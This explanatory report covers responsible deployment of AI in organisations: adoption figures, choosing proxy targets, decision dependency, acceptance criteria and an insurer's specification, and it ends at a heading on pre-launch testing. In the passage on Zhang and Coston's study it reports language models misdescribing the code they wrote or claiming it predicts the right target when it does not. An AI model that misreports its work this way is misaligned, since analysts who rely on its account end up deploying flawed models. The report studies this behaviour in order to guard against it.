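# Responsible deployment of AI in organisations: specifying goals, auditing outputs and avoiding over-trust

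## What deploying an AI system involves

An organisation deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it uses the system on its own cases. A hospital may use one to rank scans by urgency, a bank to score loan applications, and a public agency to answer citizens' questions. Deploying a system responsibly means deciding what problem it should solve, testing it in the setting where it will run, checking its outputs, and keeping the ability to overrule or replace it.

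The organisation that uses an AI system is the deployer. It has usually bought or rented the system from another company, the supplier. Much of the difficulty arises because the supplier knows how the system works, while the deployer knows the cases where it will use the system. Unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, an AI system applies patterns it has derived from data, and those patterns are hard to inspect. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, a handbook for organisations that build or use AI, gives this as the reason people need to oversee such systems and know how to override them.

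### Systems that score, write and act

A predictive model takes in the facts of a case and produces a score or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Its builders train it for one task, using past cases whose outcomes they know. Its errors are fairly easy to count, at least where the outcome later becomes known.

A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, produces text in response to instructions. It can summarise a file, draft a letter or answer a question. Because it isn't designed for the deployer's particular task, the deployer adapts it, mostly by writing instructions and supplying documents. Checking its output takes more work than checking a score, because someone has to read the text and a false statement can be as fluent as a true one.

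An agent is a system built on a general-purpose model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending emails, changing records or making payments. The consultancy McKinsey, in a survey discussed below, defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone checks its work.

An invented example shows how any of these systems could do the same job. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a claims handler confirms or overrules the recommendation before it takes effect. A predictive model could score how likely each claim is to be invalid, with a cut-off that turns the score into "pay" or "refuse". A general-purpose model could read the claimant's account alongside the policy and write a recommendation with its reasons. An agent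 could also ask the claimant for a missing receipt and issue the payment, but the insurer would then have to build in the handler's confirmation as a step the agent cannot skip.

### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the bureau's data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys to early October and found AI use rates of about 41% for firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 21% to 23% for firms with fewer than 20. The rate in finance and insurance was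 33.9% in early May, when the national rate was 19.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Figures for other rich countries look similar. The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in member countries with data used AI in 2025. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, citing the same data, gives shares of 52% for large firms and 17.4% for small ones.

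Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten respondents described regular use of AI in at least one business function.

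Much of this gap probably comes from whom the surveys count and what they ask. The headline Census figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. When the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by employment, the share for the winter of 2025–26 was 32% instead of 18%. McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries through an online survey, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes. That sample is informative about big companies but doesn't represent firms in general.

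Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms reported using it that September. By February 2026, the question covered any business function and Willison found that about 30% were using AI, but nobody can say how much of the rise was real. The question changed again in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that the data do not show that the new name caused the increase.

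Agents are less common than chatbots, and large companies account for most of their growth. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents (they had gone beyond experiments and pilots), up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares are low within any single function. IT had the highest, with 12% of all respondents scaling agents there.

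Most use is also still fairly limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace their work. The invented insurer, where a member of staff makes the final decision, is therefore closer to current practice than a fully automated one would be.

Some organisations deploy AI without having decided to. The same working paper found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had completed the bank's small-business programme, in which about 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Graduates of a business programme are not typical owners, so the figure for all small firms could be higher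 or lower. When staff bring in a tool themselves, it is quite possible that nobody has chosen the problem or tested the tool, and that nobody is responsible for it.

### Who can see and change what

The rest of this report refers to five parties. The reviewer is a staff member who checks individual outputs before they take effect. At the insurer, this is the claims handler. The auditor examines the system, or a sample of its outputs, separately from the daily work.

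| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The system's design and the supplier's own test results; seldom the deployer's cases or how they turned out | The system itself, including through updates the deployer did not request |
| Deployer | Its own cases, staff and complaints; about the inside of the system, mostly what the supplier discloses | Where the system applies, its instructions and cut-offs, who reviews it, whether it stays |
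| Reviewer | One case at a time, with the system's output beside it | The decision in that case |
| Auditor | Records of many past cases | Nothing directly; the auditor reports to someone who can act |
| Person affected | The decision, and whatever reasons the deployer gives | The facts on file, through a complaint or appeal |

Nobody in this table sees everything. A handler who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals. A supplier that updates the model may not learn that the insurer's refusals went up the next week. The supplier may also be two companies. The Australian Government distinguishes the developer of a model from the developer of the system built on it, and an insurer that buys claims software may have no contract with the model's developer.

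Under the guidance, developers should tell deployers about their test methods and known limitations, and deployers should report faults and unexpected bias back. All of them should put in writing who is accountable for monitoring performance, for human oversight and for fixing problems. People affected by a decision need a way to understand and challenge it, both for fairness and because their challenges provide evidence of errors. Complaints can reveal claims that the insurer wrongly refused, but claimants whom it wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

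### From choosing the problem to withdrawing the system

The organisation first chooses which decision or task the system should improve and how to tell whether it has improved. The manager who answers for the result should make these choices, which at the insurer means the head of claims. The supplier and the IT department can't make them because neither answers for valid claims that go unpaid. The Australian guidance calls for a written scope that covers intended uses, foreseeable misuse and the system's limits. It also calls for a risk assessment that includes the consequences of not deploying the system, which are easy to forget when the existing process has errors of its own.

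Testing should show whether the system performs well enough on the organisation's own cases. The organisation should define "well enough" precisely before anyone sees the results, because people otherwise tend to adjust the standard to fit them. A supplier's figures from another insurer's claims are useful, but they don't show how the system will perform on this organisation's claims. Under the guidance, deployers should request the supplier's methods and results and compare them with their own acceptance criteria. The owner of the testing stage should be someone who loses nothing by rejecting the system. For higher-risk uses, the guidance also calls for an independent review of the tests, from inside or outside the organisation.

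A system can pass its tests and still be unfit to go live, for instance because no one has trained the handlers or planned for an outage. The organisation therefore has to decide separately whether it is ready to run the system, and within what limits. One accountable person should sign off on that decision. The guidance calls for a documented authorisation, with reasons based on the test results.

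Once the system is running, a reviewer checks whether each output is right for the case at hand. The reviewer is responsible for that judgment, and management is responsible for providing the time, information and training to make it and the authority to disagree with the system. Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that approval can become a formality even when a person signs every decision. A recruiter who approves a shortlist, for example, chooses among candidates the system has already ranked and filtered. His piece is opinion and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it is easy to see how it could happen at the insurer. If the system shows the handler a summary instead of the claim file, the handler can catch only the errors that are visible in the summary. Bader suggests that organisations record what the system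 filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the outcome, which seems sensible and fairly easy to do.

Review deals with one case at a time, so an audit is needed to show how often the insurer's final decisions are wrong, which claimants the errors affect, and whether the error rate is changing. Whoever is responsible for the audit should work outside the claims department and report to someone above it. Under the guidance, each organisation decides, according to risk, whether a system needs regular audits, although the law may require them.

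The last stage is withdrawal, when the organisation stops using the system. Under the guidance, deployers should define the criteria for shutting a system down, choose who will oversee the shutdown, and maintain another way of carrying out critical functions. For the insurer, this means keeping enough handlers who can still decide claims without the system. The organisation needs to make these arrangements before launch, because a fallback is hard to build once the system has failed.

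In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. The deployer may have to test again after a supplier's update, and an audit can show that the insurer chose the wrong problem. A deployer could also formally carry out every duty in the guidance without catching more errors.

### Misuse and disuse

Even a well-tested system does little good if the people using it rely on it at the wrong times. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automated equipment, described two kinds of error, misuse and disuse, and researchers still use those names. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

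*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes real cases of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

Over-trust, in the sense that matters for deployers, means relying on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. The last part of that definition is important. The insurer's system might be excellent on broken windscreens and poor on water damage, and a handler who trusts it equally on both is over-trusting it on one of them. Lee and See call the ability to tell such functions apart the specificity of trust. They also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour.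 A handler with too many claims and too little time may confirm recommendations that she doubts, and a course on the limits of AI would not help her much. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, is one route to over-trust.)

Disuse often has a cause that the deployer can control. Parasuraman and Riley report that false alarms commonly cause it, and that these arise when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the event it detects occurs. If few claims are fraudulent, a detector tuned to miss almost none of them may flag mostly honest claimants. Handlers notice this and begin to ignore the flags, including the correct ones. Measures against over-trust can also cause disuse, since a handler who has learned to doubt every recommendation will overrule good ones too.

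Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator's job then consists of whatever the machine doesn't do. At the insurer, that would mean automating the recommendation first and only afterwards asking what the handler should do. They argue that such abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, which makes the people who designed the job partly responsible for a handler's mistakes.

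## Turning an organisation's goal into a task for the system

The insurer's goal might be to pay valid claims promptly and refuse invalid ones. No system can work towards this directly, because the insurer has no reliable record of which past claims were valid. It knows what its handlers decided, how much it paid and who appealed. Someone has to pick one of these, or collect something better, for the system to predict. Whatever they pick is the target, and it is also a proxy if it only stands in for what the organisation cares about.

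Test results seldom expose a poor proxy. If the insurer trains a model on past decisions and tests it on other past decisions, the mistakes that handlers made consistently will appear in both sets, and the model will score well by repeating them. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) makes this point about policing, where arrests often stand in for crime.

### How teams settle on a target

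Passi and Barocas draw on six months of fieldwork, during which one of them worked in a large company's data science team. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the contact details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or little credit history. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

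Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, and others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Because dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

That plan needed records of whom the dealers had approved, but few dealers shared them, so the team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in approvals. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that varied by source. Market research and industry lore suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances, so the task became predicting whether a person's score passed that threshold. Many people fell in a range that included scores on both sides of it, such as 476 to 525, and the models classified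 them only slightly better than chance. The company halted the project.

Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but the final task no longer involved the dealers. A system that matched people with lenders might have found the one dealer willing to finance someone with a score of 480, while one that sorted people at 500 would probably have marked that person as a bad lead for every dealer, without anybody deciding to exclude them. When the project failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling apart people with bad credit, but that explained why the team couldn't predict a credit score, which had never been the goal.

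CarCorp is one company, but data scientists elsewhere describe similar compromises. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The participants weighed five criteria when choosing a target:

- validity, meaning whether the target captures what they intend to measure
- predictive performance
- simplicity
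- portability to other sites
- the resources it would take to build and maintain

Participants didn't treat these criteria alike. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Validity had no such cut-off, and participants relaxed it when a more valid target would have been complicated or expensive. One participant, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney function was easier, but the model's inputs were so closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome that it was unclear whether the model had found anything. The participant accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate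 a method, but would have worried more if the model were being used in a clinic.

Only one participant described dropping a project over a flaw in validity. The model was supposed to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic would have run the model on everyone. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so their interviews can't show how common any of this is. Still, a deployer could put the validity requirement in writing alongside the accuracy threshold, because if only the threshold is written down, teams will probably compromise on validity first.

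### Health spending as a proxy for health need

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a well-known example of a bad proxy in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, in part because they had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, replacing cost as the proxy could have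 raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures describe one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer's team stated this limit. The mechanism could occur almost anywhere, though. For example, an insurer that used past payouts to measure the size of losses would partly be measuring how hard each claimant had bargained.

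*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional assessment of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure. That seems too harsh, because comparing the scores with another sign of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions, is a fairly standard check that would reveal the gap. However, someone has to think of illness and cost as different things before the results come in.

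### When past decisions changed the outcome

Records can mislead even when they measure the right thing. If an organisation acted on its past cases, the recorded outcomes partly reflect those actions. Zhang and Coston (2026) call this decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

Suppose a housing agency wants to help tenants who would otherwise face eviction. It has two groups of tenants, and in the past it concentrated its help on group A.

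| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of eviction without help | 50% | 30% |
| Risk of eviction with help | 20% | 15% |
| Share who received help | 90% | 10% |
| Eviction rate in the records | 23% | 28.5% |

The last row follows from the others. In group A, 90% of tenants had a 20% risk and 10% had a 50% risk, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. For group B, it is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 30% = 28.5%. A model trained on these records ranks B above A because the agency's earlier help lowered A's overall rate. The agency would then move its help away from the tenants who need it most.

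Let X be what the agency knows about a tenant beforehand. Let T be 1 if the tenant received help and 0 if not, and let Y be the recorded outcome, with 1 for eviction. Then E[Y|X] is the expected recorded outcome for tenants with characteristics X, given the mix of decisions the agency made. Y(0) is the outcome a tenant would have without help, whether or not they received any, so E[Y(0)|X] is the expected outcome for tenants with characteristics X if none of them received help. The agency wants E[Y(0)|X], which is 50% for A and 30% for B, but the model has learned E[Y|X], which is 23% for A and 28.5% for B.

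Nobody can observe Y(0) for tenants who received help. The agency can still estimate E[Y(0)|X] from its records if four assumptions hold:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of a tenant who received no help is that tenant's Y(0).
- **No interference.** Helping one tenant doesn't affect what happens to another.
- **Conditional ignorability.** Among tenants with the same X, whether someone received help is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without it.
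- **Overlap.** For every kind of tenant the model will score, there was some chance of receiving no help.

It follows that

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T=0] = E[Y|X, T=0].

The first step follows from ignorability and the second from consistency. The last expression uses only data the agency has on file, so the agency can train the model on unhelped tenants alone. The model then learns 50% for A and 30% for B, which puts them in the right order.

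Weighting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 tenants in group A, 100 received no help, and 50 of those lost their homes. Tenants in this group had a one-in-ten chance of going without help, so each unhelped tenant counts ten times. The 50 evictions therefore count as 500 among 1,000 tenants, or 50%.

Ignorability is the assumption most likely to fail, because caseworkers know things that aren't in the database. Suppose they withheld help from the tenth of group A who had mentioned on the phone that relatives would cover the rent, and these tenants had a risk of only 25%. A model trained on unhelped tenants would estimate the risk at 25% for A and 30% for B, again ranking the groups in the wrong order. The agency couldn't detect this from its records, so it would have to ask its caseworkers how they chose whom to help.

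Even a correct ranking by risk may not be what the agency needs. Here, help lowers the risk by 30 percentage points in A and 15 in B, so A comes first whether the agency ranks by risk or by benefit. If help lowered A's risk only from 50% to 45%, A would still be at greater risk, but help would reduce the risk three times as much in B. The agency therefore has to decide whether its goal is to prioritise need or benefit before it chooses the target.

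A related difficulty arises when an outcome exists only for some decisions. A bank sees defaults only among people it lent to. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this problem, known as selective labels, among five ways that recorded outcomes can mislead. The insurer likewise has no outcome for refused claims that nobody appeals.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

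Analysts now often ask a large language model to write the code for a predictive model, and they may let it choose the target too. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle decision dependency in this situation. They used three settings: screening reports of child neglect, enrolling patients in a care programme and enrolling jobseekers in training. In each setting, the right target was the expected outcome without the intervention.

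Every prompt described the problem, explained the variables and gave ten example rows. The seven versions differed in what else they included. One gave no hint about decision dependency. Three explained it in ordinary language, with increasing detail about the target, how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. One gave the target in formal notation with the ignorability assumption, one told the model to train only on untreated cases, and one supplied all of this. Each model answered each prompt 30 times per dataset, for 9,240 responses in total. The table gives the share of responses whose code used a suitable procedure.

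| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Six earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Shortest plain description | Six earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Shortest plain description | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | Six earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full specification | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

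The high score for employment without a hint may not mean much, because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included that research. The 2% score for healthcare may be a better guide to how the newer models would handle an organisation's own unfamiliar data.

Many responses described the problem correctly but left it in the code. With no hint, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, 40% of their healthcare responses and 14% of their employment responses. Many of these included a warning. Of the 86 child-welfare responses in this group, 63 stated that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst who read the explanation carefully would have known that the problem remained, but one who skimmed it could easily have seen the problem mentioned and assumed the code solved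 it.

A worse failure is to misdescribe the code or to say that it predicts the right thing when it doesn't. When the prompts included a plain description, this happened in 8.1% of the earlier models' responses but in only 2 of the newer models' 1,350. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models always wrote suitable code but named an assumption behind the procedure in only 21% of responses.

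Zhang and Coston's study has some limits. They didn't run the code, and they scored it with a language model, although the scorer's verdicts on the newer models' code matched an author's in 104 of 105 checks. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. The study also covers only decision dependency, so a model that handles this well could still accept healthcare cost as a measure of need.

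Encouragingly for deployers, one plain description was enough for the newer models. But the deployer has to supply that description, and its own staff are the ones who know whom the agency helped, why, and what happened next. Staff also have to check the code, because the explanation beside it isn't sufficient evidence of what the code does. Zhang and Coston suggest checking which columns the code uses for the outcome, the past decision and the predictors, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it produces predictions. They haven't tested whether this checklist helps in practice, but it should at least make analysts look at the choice of target themselves. This matters because AI agents can also steer experts towards a particular measure.

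### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

The easiest check is the Oracle Test, which *Ground(less) Truth* recommends. The organisation imagines that the model predicts its target perfectly, then lists the worries that would remain. A hospital with a perfect forecast of healthcare costs, for example, would still not know who is ill. The remaining worries concern the target, so more data or a better algorithm won't remove them.

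Outcome cross-validation instead uses data to test a proxy. The team trains the model on one proxy and then measures how well its scores predict other outcomes that experts expect to track the goal. A child-welfare agency could train on repeat referrals and check the scores against hospital admissions or foster care placements. If the scores predict only the outcome used in training, that outcome is probably a poor proxy.

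An organisation can also test whether a model predicts a specific wrong target. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test in which the organisation names an outcome the model should predict and one it should not, such as race. The analyst converts the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, then calculates both prediction errors for every person. The model passes only if it predicts the intended outcome better by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

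Coston tried a version of this on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The comparison covered three measures of success in law school, plus race and gender. The model passed for gender but failed badly for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice, did not pass either, because Coston could not establish that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25.

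The 91% figure needs some care, because 93% of the people in the law school data were White. Even a useless score, once rescaled, would give everyone a 93% probability of being White and would usually be nearly right. Its average log loss, a common measure of error, would be about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits evenly, such as above-median grades. This may partly explain why a version of the model trained to conceal race also failed. The original model is still a concern, because its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. An organisation using this test would do well to run a deliberately useless score through it for comparison.

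Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive because the cause may just be too few cases. Passing also proves fairly little, since a model could predict re-arrest better than race even if re-arrest is a bad measure of crime. If a model keeps failing with plenty of data, Coston recommends reconsidering the choice of target before adjusting the model.

### What instructions leave out

If a deployer uses a general-purpose model without training it, the target is whatever the written instruction describes, and most instructions are incomplete. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes, citing earlier work in linguistics, that this is normal in human communication. A new claims handler told to "read the file and recommend a decision" would know to check that the policy was in force on the day of the loss, but a language model might not check.

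Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. So an omission that does no harm at launch can start causing errors after an update the insurer didn't request.

Yang and colleagues found that writing down every requirement didn't consistently help. Models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once, and requirements can conflict. The researchers' method for choosing which requirements to include improved performance by 4.8% on average, a useful but modest gain.

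It therefore makes sense to keep two documents. The instruction is for the model and should be short enough for it to follow. The acceptance criteria are for the people who judge the output and should cover everything that matters, including requirements the instruction omits. A usable criterion is precise enough that two people checking the same output against it would usually agree. The insurer's criteria might include the following.

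| Loose wording | Acceptance criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Apply the policy" | Every recommended refusal quotes the clause it relies on, from the policy version in force on the date of loss | Software compares the quotation with the stored policy, and a handler judges whether the clause applies |
| "Summarise the claim" | The summary mentions every document that contradicts the recommendation | A handler reads the whole file and lists these documents before seeing the summary |
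| "Flag missing evidence" | If a required document is missing, the output asks for it and makes no recommendation | Staff remove a document from complete files and run them again |
| "Treat claimants fairly" | The recommendation stays the same when only the claimant's name or fluency in English changes | Staff prepare pairs of files that differ in nothing else |

Each criterion also needs a pass mark and a rank. A quotation from the wrong policy version might never be acceptable, while an incomplete summary might be tolerable in a few cases. Ranking helps when criteria conflict, for example when a complete summary would be too long for a handler to read. Some requirements don't need a language model. Ordinary software can compare the date of loss with the policy dates, and it will do so the same way after every update.

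Nobody thinks of every requirement at the start. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had to define animal diseases in veterinary records. The data scientist worked with a vet to find animals that the current definition misclassified, and they revised the definition 20 to 30 times. The insurer can do something similar by having experienced handlers read draft recommendations and explain why they would reject any of them. It should then add any reasons missing from its list of criteria.

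### Activity mistaken for results

A system can meet every criterion for its outputs without helping the organisation much. This happens easily when managers measure success by the amount of work the system produces, which is simple to count and usually rises soon after launch.

Software development shows how large the gap can be. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their use of AI tools. They compared how work changed for developers who adopted the tools and for similar developers who had not. Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

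The effect was much smaller at later stages of development. The 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, so a manager counting commits would have reported an improvement six times as large as a manager counting releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage. They think the human parts of the process limit overall output. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to do the rest of the work.

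A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial gain, and usage may take time to catch up. The study also compared matched developers rather than assigning AI use at random, so other differences between the developers could explain some of the effect. But the pattern is a good reason to measure as close to the goal as possible. If the insurer counted claims processed per handler, a wrong refusal would count as one claim processed, and the appeal might count as another. The number of days until people with valid claims receive their money would be harder to improve artificially.

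### When not to use prediction

Sometimes no available target is good enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. They identify harms and limitations that recur across these systems, and argue that developers bear the burden of justifying their use.

The cases above partly support this view, because the problems tend to occur together. In the healthcare example, an analyst could correct for the effect of past enrolment in the care programme and would still be predicting costs instead of need. People excluded by past decisions may also be missing from the data. An organisation also usually cares about more than the predicted quantity. For example, a bank that could perfectly forecast who will miss loan payments would still have to decide how much hardship to risk causing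 by refusing a loan.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn concerns like these into questions for an organisation to answer before it builds anything. The questions are meant to get people to consider and document whether the predictive task is legitimate. Without a step like this, a project tends to stop only when the model isn't accurate enough, as at CarCorp.

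The main reply is that if a model doesn't make the decision, a person will, and people also make mistakes. *Ground(less) Truth* is mostly about the flaws of proxies, but it acknowledges a long line of research in which statistical risk scores outperformed expert judgement in many prediction tasks. Biased models can also be evidence of biased people. Coston recounts how an admissions algorithm at St George's, a medical school, learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Scrapping the algorithm would not by itself have made the human process fair.

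The strength of this reply depends on the target. Studies that compare people with models usually score both on the recorded outcome, which the model was built to predict, while people may have been pursuing something broader. If the recorded outcome is close to the real goal, a model's advantage is good evidence for using it. If it is a poor proxy, the comparison shows little about either side, and it certainly doesn't show that the people were right. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the organisation, as Wang and colleagues do, since it holds the data and chooses the target. But the standard should be whether the system improves on the existing process, since neither the handlers nor any system would meet a standard of perfection.

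A simple rule is often a third option. An insurer could pay all windscreen claims below a certain amount without assessing them and inspect a few afterwards. It would pay some invalid claims, but it could estimate the cost, and claimants could understand the rule.

Accusing someone of fraud is a good task to leave to people, because fraud depends on intent, which claim records don't contain. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a model to detect benefit fraud, but according to Coston, the model's target was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. This grouped honest mistakes with deliberate fraud. Investigations later found that the model made systematically more errors for some groups, by characteristics including age and disability. The insurer's system could flag that two documents disagree and leave people to decide whether the claimant lied.

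### A specification for the insurer

The insurer's records contain two tempting targets for the system. One is agreement with past handlers. Every claim has a decision attached, so the data are plentiful and free, and a system that agrees with experienced staff will be easy to introduce. But this measure can rank a worse system above a better one. If the handlers decided 5% of past claims wrongly, a system that got every claim right would score 95%, while one that copied every decision, mistakes included, would score 100%.

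The other target is a low number of appeals, which is attractive because it depends on claimants instead of staff. The simplest way to avoid appeals is to pay everyone, but if the insurer also limits total payouts, the system can do well by refusing people who are unlikely to complain. If it wrongly refuses 100 valid claims and half of those claimants appeal, the insurer receives 50 appeals. If it instead refuses 100 claimants of whom only 5% appeal, the insurer receives five, though the harm is similar. The people who don't appeal may be ill, busy or unsure of their rights, so this target could steer wrong refusals towards those least able to fight them.

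Both targets fail the Oracle Test. Even a perfect prediction of what a past handler would do would reproduce the handler's errors, and knowing exactly who will appeal doesn't show whose claim was valid.

A better target is whether the policy covered the loss. To establish this, two senior handlers could separately examine the full file without seeing the original decision or the system's recommendation, and a third could settle disagreements. This target largely avoids decision dependency, because the insurer's later decision can't change whether the policy covered a burst pipe. But the evidence on file still depends on past handling. If the first handler never asked for a receipt, a valid claim may look weak, so the senior handlers need permission to request missing evidence.

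Examining every claim this way is too expensive, but the insurer could train the system on the plentiful past decisions and judge it on a smaller set of claims that the senior handlers have examined. Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy bridging. One of their participants used it to estimate pupils' reading ability from an early lesson in a learning program, after checking the estimates against the few proper test scores available. The insurer can decide the size of the examined set at the testing stage.

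| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend paying or refusing a claim, for a handler to confirm or overrule |
| Target | Whether the policy covered the loss, in the judgement of two senior handlers with the full file |
| Cases for judging the system | A random sample of all claims, including ones the insurer refused and nobody appealed |
| Errors to count | Wrong refusals and wrong payments, separately and for each type of claim |
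| Result to track | Days until people with covered losses receive payment |
| When to make no recommendation | A required document is missing, or senior handlers often disagree about the relevant clause |
| Outside the system's task | Deciding whether a claimant acted dishonestly |

The head of claims still has to decide how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payment. Suppose it is five times as bad, and let p be the probability that a claim is invalid. Refusing the claim then has an expected harm of 5 × (1 − p), and paying it has an expected harm of p, so refusal is better only when p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. If the two errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. A supplier that ships the system with a 50% cut-off has therefore made this judgement for the insurer, perhaps without anyone at the insurer noticing.

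## Testing the system before launch

Once the insurer has a specification, it can measure how often the system gets claims wrong. The supplier will usually offer its own figure, often from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A good benchmark score is a reason to consider a system, but it can mislead in several ways.

The supplier's test cases may be tidier than the insurer's, with complete files instead of blurred photographs of receipts. Benchmarks also tend to count every error equally, whereas the head of claims regards a wrong refusal as five times as bad as a wrong payment. The test's answer key can contain mistakes too, or the model's training data may have included the questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model score well by remembering the answers.

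A regulator's approval does not guarantee that anyone has tested how well a system works in practice. HealthDay (2026) describes an analysis of the 1,357 medical devices with AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by early December 2025. Only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### The Epic sepsis model

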